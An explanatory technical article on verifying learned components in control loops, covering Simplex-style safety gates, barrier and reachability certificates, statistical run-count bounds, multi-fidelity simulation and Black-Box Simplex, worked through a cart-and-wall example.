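# Verifying learned components in control loops that rely on occasional expensive checks

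## What is a control loop that relies on rare expensive checks?

In a control loop, a controller measures a physical or simulated system, works out an action, applies it and measures again. Thermostats, autopilots and the software that keeps a robot on its path all work this way. Engineers call the system the plant, and the numbers that describe it at one moment, such as position and speed, its state. A digital controller reads the state and issues a new command at fixed intervals, called control steps, often many times a second. Each command responds to the measured effect of earlier ones, and this feedback lets the loop correct unforeseen disturbances.

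Many newer control loops include at least one learned component, which engineers fit to data instead of deriving from known laws. A trained neural network can usually answer within a control step, whereas a detailed simulation or a full optimisation may need seconds or hours. But nobody can list in advance the states in which the network's answer will be wrong. One way to get both speed and trust is to let the learned component run the loop and occasionally consult a slower, trustworthy source of answers, called the reference. Each consultation is a check. Whether such a loop is safe depends on what can happen to the plant between checks and on how much engineers can infer from a few checks about the unchecked steps.

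### A cart, a wall and the safe set

For example, a cart rolls along a straight track towards a wall. Its speed never exceeds 2 m/s and its brakes slow it at 4 m/s², so from full speed it stops in 0.5 s and covers 0.5 m. A learned controller chooses 50 times a second how hard to accelerate or brake. Each control step therefore lasts 20 ms, during which the cart covers at most 4 cm. A trusted check of the controller's proposals takes up to 0.3 s. In that time the controller goes through 15 control steps and the cart can travel 0.6 m, more than its stopping distance.

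The cart is the plant, and its state consists of its speed and its distance from the wall. The cart must not touch the wall. This is a constraint, a condition that the state has to satisfy at all times. Predicting the next state and rejecting any action that would put the cart into the wall is not enough to enforce it. At full speed, this test rejects nothing until the wall is less than 4 cm away. Full braking over those 4 cm slows the cart only from 2 m/s to about 1.9 m/s, so it hits the wall almost as hard as it would without the test. As Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, physical systems have inertia, so by the time the next state looks bad it may be too late to act.

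*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial, therefore distinguishes states that satisfy the constraints from states that are safe. It gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. A safe set is a set of states that satisfy the constraints and from which some control keeps the plant inside the set forever. The cart needs v²/8 metres to brake from speed v, so its largest safe set consists of all states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/8. That distance is 0.5 m at 2 m/s and 12.5 cm at 1 m/s. A cart 0.3 m from the wall at full speed satisfies the constraint, but it will hit the wall at about 1.3 m/s or faster whatever the controller does.

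Once the safe set is known, looking one step ahead is again a sound test, provided the model of the plant is right. If the proposed action leads to a state inside the safe set, the loop can execute it, because full braking will still be available afterwards. If the action leads outside the set, the cart brakes immediately.

Looking further ahead along the learned controller's own path does not guarantee safety. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a three-state plant. From the starting state, the untrusted controller moves to a middle state that violates nothing, but from there both the untrusted controller and the backup lead to the unsafe state. A one-step test allows the move to the middle state. A longer test can catch the problem, but it too fails if the path from the middle state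 to the unsafe one is longer than the test looks ahead. The known remedy is to require that the next state lie in a set of safe states that the backup controller never leaves. Miller and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the plant safe, but object that it can be needlessly strict. In their second example, the untrusted controller would have returned from the middle state by itself, so the rule forbids a harmless move. They propose learning the switching rule by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, with a penalty for unsafe states so large that the best-scoring rule is also safe wherever a safe rule exists.

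### Three places for a learned component

The cart's learned component is a controller, which chooses actions. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of controller on a wheeled delivery robot. They trained a neural network to imitate recordings of a person driving the robot, a method called behavioural cloning.

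A learned component can also be a model of the plant. It predicts what the plant will do, and another part of the loop uses the prediction to select actions. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model in this role to forecast the motion of objects in orbit. When such a model is wrong, a planner that works correctly can still select a bad action.

The third role is the certificate, a function of the state whose properties, once verified, prove that the plant stays in a safe set. For the cart, the distance to the wall minus v²/8 is a certificate. It is zero or more exactly when the state is in the safe set, and full braking keeps it constant until the cart stops. Finding such a function by hand is hard for a plant with more complicated motion and limited actuators. Jäger and colleagues call this an open problem, and researchers have recently applied machine learning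 to it. An error in the certificate is especially troublesome because the certificate is used to check actions proposed by other components, so a faulty one can approve a bad action from an untrusted controller.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard way to supervise an untrusted controller, the Simplex architecture, is older than the present interest in neural networks. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published the article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the article's core as a switch between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one. The high-performance controller normally runs the plant but may be too complex to verify. The high-assurance controller is simple enough to verify and serves as the fallback. A decision rule, here called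 the gate, switches control to the fallback before the plant can leave the region from which the fallback can recover it.

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting routine but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast routine rearrange the list, prevent it from adding, deleting or altering any item, and set a timer. If it finishes in time, a quick pass through the list checks that the items are in order. If it runs out of time or fails the check, the slow routine sorts the list. The result is correct however bad the fast routine is. Sha also points to the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that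 the secondary controller can stabilise.

In control, unlike in sorting, there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct, but it may still be possible to tell whether the fallback can recover from the state the command leads to. The gate therefore checks that state rather than the quality of the command. This explains much of the gate's appeal for learned controllers. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, the safety proof assumes nothing about the supervised controller, so the proof does not get harder when that controller grows, and engineers need not repeat it after retraining.

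Several papers from 2026 place learned components in this pattern. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues (2026) apply it to obstacle detection in self-driving cars. When their gate rejects a proposal, it sends the violated constraints back to the learned layer and requests a new proposal, and the fallback acts only if that one fails too. They prove that the executed action always satisfies the safety constraints if the verifier never passes an unsafe action, every state the vehicle can reach has a safe action, and the safety software operates within its stated limits. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its checkpoints within its remaining budget, rather than testing for collisions. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng,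 Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a research agenda, without experiments, for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models, with Simplex as the runtime layer.

### What a check consists of

Forward simulation is the simplest kind of check. The gate uses a trusted model to simulate the fallback from the state that the proposed action would produce. It allows the action only if the simulated path violates no constraint and ends in a state where the plant can safely remain, such as standstill. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters works on this principle, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. It projects a recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, and takes over when the projected path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues report that in May 2016 it recovered an unconscious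 student pilot's aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. They also caution that the forecast becomes more sensitive to noise as the simulated recovery gets longer.

Simulating a single path assumes that the model and the measured state are exact, whereas computing a reachable set allows for error in both. The set contains every state the plant could be in after a given time, and the action passes only if none of them is unsafe. The true sets have curved shapes, which the computer has to enclose in simpler ones. The extra volume accumulates from step to step, so the check rejects some harmless actions. Some methods keep the enclosure tight, but according to Jäger and colleagues they are typically too slow to run inside the loop when the plant's equations are nonlinear.

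A full optimisation searches for a good plan instead of testing a given one. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a chaser spacecraft must stay at least 0.5 km from a target. At each one-second step, a solver looks for a series of thrusts that satisfies every constraint and ends on a path that stays clear of the target without further thrust. If the solver finds one, the state counts as safe.

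Sometimes the reference is a first-principles calculation, which derives the answer from the laws of physics, independently of the training data. Grosvenor and colleagues describe a system built by their company, MSBAI, in which learned models propose and rank actions, a rules engine compares each consequential action with hard limits, and a validated physics solver makes the decision. Whatever the merits of the product, their argument for an outside reference is that a learned model's confidence in its own answer shares all the model's blind spots, so it can be high in conditions the model has never met.

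The last kind of check is to wait and measure what the plant does. Grosvenor and colleagues use the gap between a learned forecast and the later observation as a sign that something unusual is happening. A faulty model of the plant cannot corrupt this check, although a faulty sensor can.

### What a check costs, and when it comes

Engineers need to distinguish three ways in which a check can be expensive. One is delay, the time between requesting a check and receiving its result. When a loop has to act on the result, the worst-case delay matters much more than the average. In the robot trials of Jäger and colleagues, the gate took 0.028 ms on average but 4.13 ms at worst, almost 150 times as long. Mehmood and colleagues store a previously checked plan to deal with late results. Unlike a moving cart, a simulated plant can pause until the result arrives.

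Computing power also limits how often a check can run. Hobbs and colleagues note that limits on size, weight and electrical power, together with vibration and radiation, restrict the computers a vehicle can carry. A check may be quick enough for the loop and still use too much of the processor to run at every step.

Third, a check can be expensive because it requires a label or an experiment. Testing a sample in a laboratory, asking an expert or running a part until it breaks uses up material or working time, and a faster computer does not help.

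How a check can be used depends on when it finishes. A check that finishes before the action can prevent harm, because the gate can withhold the action. A later check may show that the cart's controller misjudged its braking distance, but only after the cart has moved. Engineers can still use that result to correct the learned component, keep a larger distance from the constraint, or estimate through statistical monitoring how often unchecked steps go wrong. Measured outcomes always arrive after the action, but a simulation can finish before or after it, depending on how long it takes.

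Some designs avoid rare checks by making the check fast enough to run at every step. Jäger and colleagues did the slow computation in advance. They divided the robot's possible states into cells, computed reachable sets for the fallback from each cell, and kept the cells from which the fallback provably returns the robot towards its path without straying more than 1 m. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each of the 24 fallback configurations they compared. On the robot, the gate only predicts the next state and looks up whether it lies in a stored cell, so it fits easily into a 50 ms control step.

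The saving made the system depend on the model behind the stored cells. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one step ahead kept the robot within 1 m in all 4,000 runs, even though the experimenters inverted the controller's steering for three seconds in each. On the real robot, one-step prediction failed with every configuration, and the largest deviation exceeded 11 m. Only predicting 15 steps (0.75 s) ahead kept every trial within the limit, and the experimenters found that figure by testing, without a proof. With the cloned controller, they used 12 steps and recorded three runs of the real robot on an urban track. Excluding the start and end of each run, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 m, but three runs give little evidence about rare failures.

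The cart's check can take longer than a control step. One processor is guaranteed to check only one proposal in 15. Fifteen processors in parallel could check every proposal, but each verdict could still arrive 0.3 s after the state it refers to. Suppose a check begins when the cart is moving at full speed 0.55 m from the wall, inside the safe set with 5 cm to spare. If the cart keeps its speed while it waits, it reaches the wall after 0.275 s, possibly before the verdict arrives.

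## What can be verified before the loop runs?

A check has no deadline before the cart starts to move, so a proof can take hours. If engineers can prove in advance that a learned component behaves correctly in every state of some region, the loop needs no slow check in that region.

The most direct method is to try every input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes comparing a neural network with trusted lookup tables at every point of a grid over its inputs and storing each deviation as a correction, so that the corrected network has no error on the grid. The number of grid points limits this method. With 100 values per variable, the cart's two state variables give 10,000 points, but six variables give 10¹², which would take more than 11 days to check at a million points per second. Formal verification proves a property for whole blocks of states at once, so it doesn't have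 to check each point.

### The conditions on a certificate

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train barrier certificates in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*. A barrier certificate is a function B of the plant's state that is positive at every unsafe state, zero or negative at every possible starting state, and, wherever it equals zero, decreasing as the plant moves. For the plant to get from a starting state to an unsafe one, B would have to rise through zero, which the last condition rules out. To test that condition, a verifier multiplies the slope of B along each state variable by the speed at which that variable changes, and adds the products. The speeds come from the plant's equations of motion, so the proof needs a model of the plant.

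A reachability certificate approximates the worst constraint violation that lies ahead of the plant from a given state. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, work in discrete control steps. Let h(x) be positive when state x violates a constraint, and let f(x) be the state one step later if the fallback is in control. The certificate V then has to satisfy two conditions for every state x:

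- if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0;
- if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

The first condition excludes states that violate the constraint from the certified set, and the second keeps the plant inside that set. For the cart moving at speed v at distance d from the wall, V = v²/8 − d satisfies both. (This is the earlier certificate with its sign reversed; papers differ on which side of zero is safe.) In a 20 ms step of full braking, the speed drops by 0.08 m/s, so v²/8 drops by 0.02v − 0.0008 metres. The cart travels exactly that far in the step, so d drops by the same amount, V stays the same, and the second condition holds.

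Both certificates assume a fixed controller, whereas a control barrier function requires only that a suitable action exist. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) counts a state as safe when B(x) ≥ 0. In each such state, some available action must keep the rate of change of B at or above −αB(x), where α is a positive constant. B can therefore fall quickly deep inside the safe set but must not fall at its edge. While the loop runs, the gate can admit any action that satisfies the inequality.

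In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) train a certificate that takes both the state and the proposed action as inputs. Their gate needs no plant model during operation, but the proof done beforehand requires one.

### Training, counterexample, retraining

A network can satisfy its conditions at every state in the training data and still break them at states in between. The usual remedy is a cycle called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Engineers train the network, then a verifier searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition. If it finds one, the engineers add that state to the training data and retrain. The certificate is finished when the verifier proves that no such state exists, though the verifier may run out of time without an answer.

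The verifier's search is hard. Many of these networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. An exact verifier has to work out which units can be on together, and 64 units allow 2⁶⁴ combinations, though a good solver rules out most of them many at a time. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) note in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids very long running times in the worst case.

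Relaxed verifiers are faster. They compute upper and lower bounds on the network's output over a block of states, and if the bounds meet the condition, so does the output for every state in the block. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier must split the block and try again, or hand it to an exact method. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) gives times for three networks on an aircraft collision-avoidance task with 304,000 blocks. A relaxed verifier proved 70% to 84% of the blocks safe in 7 to 15 minutes. Complete verification took 198 hours for one network, 9 hours for another and 4 hours 20 minutes for the third, so how a network is built and trained can matter as much as the choice of verifier.

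It therefore helps to remove most violations before calling an exact verifier. An earlier method looks for them with a gradient-based attack, which starts from a sampled state and moves in the direction that makes the violation worse. This finds isolated points and can miss whole regions. Clement and colleagues instead train an ensemble of decision trees to map the regions where the conditions fail. They draw many states from those regions, test each one exactly and retrain on the real violations. They call the exact verifier only after several rounds without a new violation. The proof comes from that verifier, so it does not depend on the trees being right.

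Another approach uses the verifier during training. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that relaxed bounds come from ordinary matrix operations, so a training algorithm can adjust the network to tighten them. Chaudhury and colleagues trained controllers this way for a unicycle model and for a quadrotor with six state variables. Two of their unicycle controllers drive almost identically, but the one trained with a heavier penalty on loose bounds has much tighter computed reachable sets. With tighter bounds, a quick verifier is enough, and it can even repeat the check during operation. Kranzlmüller and colleagues compute their whole training loss from bounds over sets of states. A loss of zero is a proof, so they need no separate verification step.

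### System sizes, times and success rates

Clement and colleagues compared the gradient attack with their region mapping on five simulated plants. Every certificate was a network with two layers of 32 units, and each attempt had a 150-minute limit. The certified share in the table is the proportion of safe states that the certificate classifies as safe. They estimated it from 100,000 random states, counting a state as safe if the fallback violated no constraint in the next 100 steps. The figures are averages over three random initialisations.

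| Plant | State variables | Gradient attack: certified share, time | Region mapping: certified share, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9%, 4 min | 97.4%, 2 min |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3%, 97 min | 94.6%, 21 min |
| Model racing car | 4 | no certificate in time | 61.6%, 29 min |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 45.9%, 139 min | 45.0%, 33 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0%, 133 min | 69.9%, 29 min |

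The times varied widely, and for the robot arm with the gradient attack, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. The certified shares matter just as much, because a gate with a small certified set rejects many harmless actions. For the pole on a cart, both methods missed more than half of the safe states, and region mapping certified slightly less than the gradient attack. The reported explanation for region mapping's shortfall is that its rectangular boxes cover the curved boundary of the violating regions only coarsely.

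Retraining can even shrink the certified set to nothing, since a certificate under which no state counts as safe trivially meets both conditions. This happened to the ordinary network that Li and colleagues used for comparison, whose verified set was empty on all four tasks. They avoided this by using a network that processes the state and the action in separate branches and multiplies the results. Its verified sets ranged in size from 0.47 to 0.69.

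Kranzlmüller and colleagues report the best success rate. They tested 13 benchmark systems with two to nine state variables, ten times each from different random starting weights, and obtained a valid certificate every time. Average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL, an established tool that runs the counterexample cycle, succeeded in 70% and 80% of attempts on linear systems with six and eight variables, respectively. But the new method was slowest on a system with only two variables, which FOSSIL solved in 0.1 seconds. Its success rate also depends on choosing a suitable network for each system. In a separate test on that two-variable system, the simplest network never produced a certificate, and the deepest one succeeded in at most 90% of attempts.

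Vertovec and colleagues verified networks that were already trained. Their method splits the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and subdivides each one until linear bounds show whether the required property holds there. It took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on two benchmarks, while dReal, a solver that works with the exact formulas, took 635 and 1,820 seconds. The method also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time on the same network. The hardest case took 36 minutes and about three million regions, although its network had only two 64-unit layers.

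In these papers, a proof takes between a second and a few hours for plants with up to nine state variables and networks with up to about 500 units. A controller that reads camera images has thousands of inputs, far more than any controller verified in these papers.

### The plant model behind the proof

Each proof is about a set of equations, so it applies to the real plant only as far as those equations are accurate. Kranzlmüller and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known and free of disturbances. Vertovec and colleagues can work with less information, such as a guaranteed limit on how fast the dynamics change from one state to the next. Clement and colleagues verify a neural approximation of the plant under its fallback, and their safety theorem assumes that the approximation is exact everywhere in the certified set. They suggest that adding a margin to the second condition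 could account for the approximation's error, but they do not include one.

A small modelling error can break the cart's guarantee. Suppose the brakes deliver 3.8 m/s² instead of 4. The cart then needs 52.6 cm to stop from 2 m/s. At the edge of the certified set it has only 50 cm, so it hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s, even though the proof contains no mistake.

The racing-car experiments of Clement and colleagues show the same dependence. In a detailed simulation with random obstacles, the car collided in four of five runs when the fallback drove alone. The proof that the fallback keeps the car in the certified set holds only if the car starts there and the free corridor keeps its width, as it does in the verified model. The complete loop, which also braked when the predicted state left the certified set, finished all five runs without a collision. The proof does not cover that braking rule,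 so the evidence for it is those five runs.

### How many clean runs are enough?

When a proof is not feasible, engineers can run the loop many times from randomly drawn conditions and count the failures. This requires only a simulator or the plant itself, not equations.

Let p be the probability that a run fails. If the runs are independent, all n of them succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When engineers do see n clean runs, they can reject, at 95% confidence, every value of p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and

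p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that fewer than 1 run in 10,000 fails, engineers need about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 runs in total if one fails. The exact formula is better when there are few runs. By that formula, five clean runs, as in the racing-car simulation, only show that the failure probability is below 45%.

The count refers to whole runs, because successive control steps in a run depend on each other. If a run of the cart lasts one minute and a detailed simulation of it takes ten, 30,000 runs occupy one computer for 5,000 hours, or about seven months. Even then, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per run adds up to nearly 5% over an eight-hour day of 480 runs.

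In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) made early use of sampling to validate a learned controller. A model predictive controller plans the next stretch of motion by solving an optimisation problem at each control step, which can be too slow for the loop. They designed one to tolerate any error in its commands up to a fixed size, then trained a neural network to imitate it. The network only had to keep its error within that limit. To check this, they simulated the loop from random starting states and counted the runs in which the error stayed within the limit throughout.

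Hoeffding's inequality turns the count of bad runs into a guarantee. In its one-sided form, the probability that the true share of bad runs exceeds the observed share by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of runs. For ε = 1% and 95% confidence, this takes about 15,000 runs. The rule of three gives a 1% bound after about 300, but only if none of them fails. Hoeffding's inequality still applies when some do. With 30 bad runs in 15,000, for example, the true share is below 1.2% at the same confidence. For rare failures, the inequality needs far more runs than necessary, and setting ε to 1 in 10,000 would take 150 million.

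### Mixing cheap and expensive simulations

A cheap simulator can make up for a shortage of expensive runs if the two tend to agree. Engineers run the cheap simulator m times and repeat n of those runs, with the same starting state and the same random disturbances, on the expensive one. Let Hₙ be the average result of the n expensive runs. Let Lₙ be the cheap simulator's average over the same n runs and Lₘ its average over all m. The control-variate estimate is

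Hₙ + a(Lₘ − Lₙ),

where a is a weight. If the n paired runs happened to be unusually harmless, Lₙ will probably be below Lₘ, and the second term corrects for this. The two cheap averages have the same expected value, so the correction adds no bias, however poor the cheap simulator is.

Let σ² be the variance of one expensive result, τ² that of one cheap result, and ρ the correlation between them. The variance of the estimate is

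σ²/n + (1/n − 1/m)(a²τ² − 2aρστ).

It is smallest for a = ρσ/τ, which gives

σ²[(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/m].

With ρ = 0.95, n = 100 and m = 10,000, the bracket equals 0.00107. Without the cheap simulator it would be 1/100, so the variance falls by a factor of about 9.4, and 100 expensive runs give the precision of 939. More cheap runs would add little, because the factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − ρ²), about 10.3. The saving also depends on how much computing time a cheap run takes. If it takes a thousandth as long as an expensive run, the 10,000 cheap runs add the equivalent of 10 expensive runs. If it takes a tenth as long, they add 1,000, and the engineers would get a more precise estimate by using all the computing time for expensive runs.

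*Multi-Level Multi-Fidelity Methods for Path Integral and Safe Control* (Wang, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) extends the estimate to several levels of simulator, which may differ in their time steps and in how many state variables they include. It also derives how to divide a fixed amount of compute among them: the number of runs at each level should be proportional to the square root of the ratio between the variance that level contributes and the compute each run takes. With ρ = 0.95 and a high-fidelity run that takes 1,000 times as much compute as a low-fidelity one, that means about 96 low-fidelity runs for each high-fidelity run, close to the split above. The shared runs are essential, because the paper shows that the same weights without sharing give a larger variance than high-fidelity runs alone.

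The main test estimated the probability that five randomly disturbed variables would all stay at or above zero for one unit of time. The simplest level simulated only one of the variables, and the most detailed simulated all five and was assumed to need 500 times as much computation. The average of 100 million ordinary runs served as the true value. For the same amount of computation, the combined method had a smaller error than ordinary sampling and methods that vary only the time step or only the model. A second test used the method to compute control commands for a plant with a single state variable. It performed nearly as well as the most accurate model with less computation. Both plants are simple and the amounts of computation are assumed, so the tests support the principle more than any particular saving.

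Rare failure rates are harder to estimate than this arithmetic suggests. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 fails on the expensive simulator, and the cheap one predicts half of these failures and raises one false alarm for each failure it predicts correctly. The two simulators agree in 99.9% of runs, but their correlation is only 0.5, so using the cheap one can reduce the variance by at most 25%. Moreover, 100 paired runs would probably contain no failures, so engineers could not measure the correlation, which Wang and colleagues treat as known in their theory.

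### Searching for failures

Engineers can use falsification to search for failures rather than estimate how common they are. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) scores each run by how far the plant stayed from breaking its requirements, with a negative score for a violation. A statistical model predicts the score for untried conditions and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. It treats the score from a slow, high-fidelity simulator as a multiple of the score from a faster, low-fidelity one plus a gap, and learns the multiple and the gap from the runs. At each step, the algorithm picks the conditions and simulator expected to give the most information about the worst case per unit of computing time.

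One study tested a search for violations that mixes cheap and expensive simulator runs. It used trained controllers on three standard simulated tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a steep hill and landing a spacecraft. An expensive run cost five times as much as a cheap one. The mixed search needed about 10% to 24% fewer expensive runs than a search on the expensive simulator alone. But on the landing task, the expensive-only search found the worst violation, with an average score of −0.55 against −0.36 and −0.49 for the two mixed versions. The cheap simulators were copies of the expensive one with added noise or rounded numbers, and a simulator with simplified physics may agree with the original less well.

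Any failure that such a search finds is real and useful for retraining. If the search finds none, that gives no bound on the failure probability, because the algorithm does not choose conditions at random from those the plant will operate under, so engineers cannot count its runs towards the 30,000.

### Shifting a surrogate to the safe side

Some learned components replace a slow calculation and are dangerous only when they err in one direction. For example, an aircraft has to predict its braking distance to warn its pilots of a runway overrun. Overestimating the distance may cause a needless warning, but the pilots may get no warning if the prediction is too short. The trusted physics model needs too much computation for the onboard computer, so engineers train a small neural network, called a surrogate, to approximate it. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network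 Surrogates* (Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta, 2020) defines such a surrogate as safe if it overestimates the physics model's prediction with high probability.

The method adds a constant to every prediction. To choose the constant, engineers compare the surrogate with the reference on a separate calibration set and take the largest under-estimate, so that no prediction in the set remains too low. An ordinary test does not allow the same data to be used both to choose the shift and to judge it. The method therefore uses an inequality that holds for all possible shifts at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. This Bernstein-type inequality is tighter than Hoeffding's when failures are rare.

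Ducoffe reports results for an industrial braking-distance model, with 544,000 training samples and 181,000 each for calibration and testing. Before the shift, the surrogate under-estimated the distance in more than half of the test cases, as expected from a network trained to predict a central value. After the shift, it did so in at most 1 in 100,000 test cases. The guaranteed upper bound on the rate was 4 in 10,000, at a confidence level of 1 − 10⁻⁹. For comparison, a shift fixed in advance that produced no under-estimates in 181,000 samples would have given a bound of about 1.1 in 10,000 at the same confidence.

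The shift raised the mean squared error from 5.3 for an ordinary surrogate to 94 for one trained with a loss function that accounts for the shift, so the typical error became about four times as large. With the other loss functions, the mean squared error rose to 112 or more.

A guarantee without exceptions is possible if the reference never decreases when an input increases. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, divide the input space into boxes and train a network that also never decreases, which they ensure by allowing no negative weights. At the lowest corner of each box, the network has to predict at least what the reference gives at the highest corner. It then over-estimates the reference everywhere in the box. For the cart, if a box covers speeds from 1.0 to 1.1 m/s, the network must predict at least 15.1 cm at 1.0 m/s, where the true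 braking distance is 12.5 cm. Smaller boxes reduce the excess, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

This stronger guarantee makes the network much less accurate. In Ducoffe's comparison on industrial data, the guaranteed network had a root-mean-square error of 446, against 3.3 for an ordinary one. Neither method helps when errors in either direction can be dangerous, as with a steering command.

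### What advance verification leaves open

A proof covers the region that the engineers chose, and a sampling bound covers the distribution from which they drew the runs. Ducoffe stresses the choice of distribution. Suppose a surrogate fails in 1 of 10,000 cases spread evenly over all inputs, and all the failures lie in a region that makes up 1% of those inputs. If an aircraft always operates in that region, the surrogate will fail in 1 of 100 cases. A bound can still be used when the mismatch is limited. If no region occurs more than five times as often in operation as in the tests, the failure probability is at most five times the tested bound. There is no such factor for states that never occurred in the tests.

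The plant may also change after the proof, as brakes wear and payloads vary. Engineers can allow for some of this by verifying a range of plants. If they assume that the cart's brakes deliver only 3.5 m/s², the required distance at full speed grows from 50 to 57 cm, and the certificate stays valid until the brakes fall below that figure. Detecting when they do requires checks during operation.

Finally, engineers may have to repeat verification when they update a learned component. A retrained controller behind a verified gate needs no new proof, but a new certificate, fallback or surrogate needs a new proof or a new set of runs. Testing more versions also makes it more likely that one that fails too often will pass by chance. Suppose a team tests 20 versions with 30,000 runs each, and every version fails on average once in 10,000 runs. Each version has a 5% chance of finishing its runs without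 a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. To reduce that to 5%, the team would have to require about 60,000 runs without a failure from every version.

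## How does the loop stay safe when a check fails or arrives late?

When the cart is 0.55 m from the wall at full speed, it can stay safe during the 0.3 s that a check may take by following a plan that has already passed one. That plan can keep the cart at full speed for one more control step, which uses 4 of the 5 cm to spare, and must then brake to a stop. If a new plan passes its check in time, it replaces the old one. If the new plan fails, or no result arrives in time, the cart follows the old plan and stops 1 cm from the wall.

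Many gates for slow or unreliable checks always store a complete plan that has passed the check, and replace it only with another plan that has passed. If a result arrives late, the stored plan stays in place, just as it does after a rejection.

By the time a late verdict arrives, the cart's state has changed. In the example, the cart has slowed to 0.88 m/s after 15 control steps, so a plan made for the state in which the check began no longer fits. The gate should instead test a new plan from the state the cart will be in when the verdict is due, which it can predict from the stored plan. Suppose the cart is moving at full speed 2 m from the wall, and its stored plan is to keep that speed for 0.3 s and then brake. The gate tests whether the cart can postpone braking by another 0.3 s. The cart would need 1.7 m in total to stop, so the plan passes. When the verdict arrives, the cart is 1.4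 m from the wall. Postponing again would also take 1.7 m, so the gate rejects it, and the cart starts braking at 0.8 m and stops 0.3 m from the wall. With an instant check at every step, it could have stopped within 4 cm of the wall. The slow check makes the cart stop farther from the wall than necessary, but the cart never leaves its safe set.

### Black-Box Simplex

The classic Simplex architecture needs a fallback controller that engineers have verified in advance. Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex architecture removes this requirement. Its main and fallback controllers may both be unverified neural networks, because the gate checks every plan they produce.

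A plan here is a finite sequence of commands. It is permanently safe from a given state if the plant, starting there, satisfies its constraints at every step when it executes the commands in order and then repeats the last one forever, under any disturbances within the assumed limits. For the cart, a plan of 25 full-braking commands is permanently safe from anywhere in the safe set. It stops the cart from any speed up to 2 m/s, and further braking keeps it stopped.

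At each control step, the loop does the following:

1. The main controller reads the state and proposes one command.
2. The fallback controller adds further commands, meant to bring the plant to safety from the state that the proposed command leads to.
3. The gate checks the whole sequence with a trusted model. If the sequence is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the gate keeps the stored one.
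4. The gate sends the first command of the stored sequence to the plant and deletes it from the sequence. If only one command is left, the gate sends it but does not delete it.

The safety proof shows by induction that the stored sequence is permanently safe from the current state at every step. The proof assumes this at the start. Suppose it holds at some step. The gate may replace the sequence, but only with another permanently safe one. It then sends the first command, and the plant moves to a state that satisfies the constraints. The remaining commands are permanently safe from that state because they are the rest of a sequence that keeps the plant within its constraints under every allowed disturbance. The stored sequence is therefore still permanently safe at the next step. Since every command comes from the stored sequence, the plant never violates a constraint. The proof assumes nothing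 about either controller, so it holds even if both are wrong at the same time.

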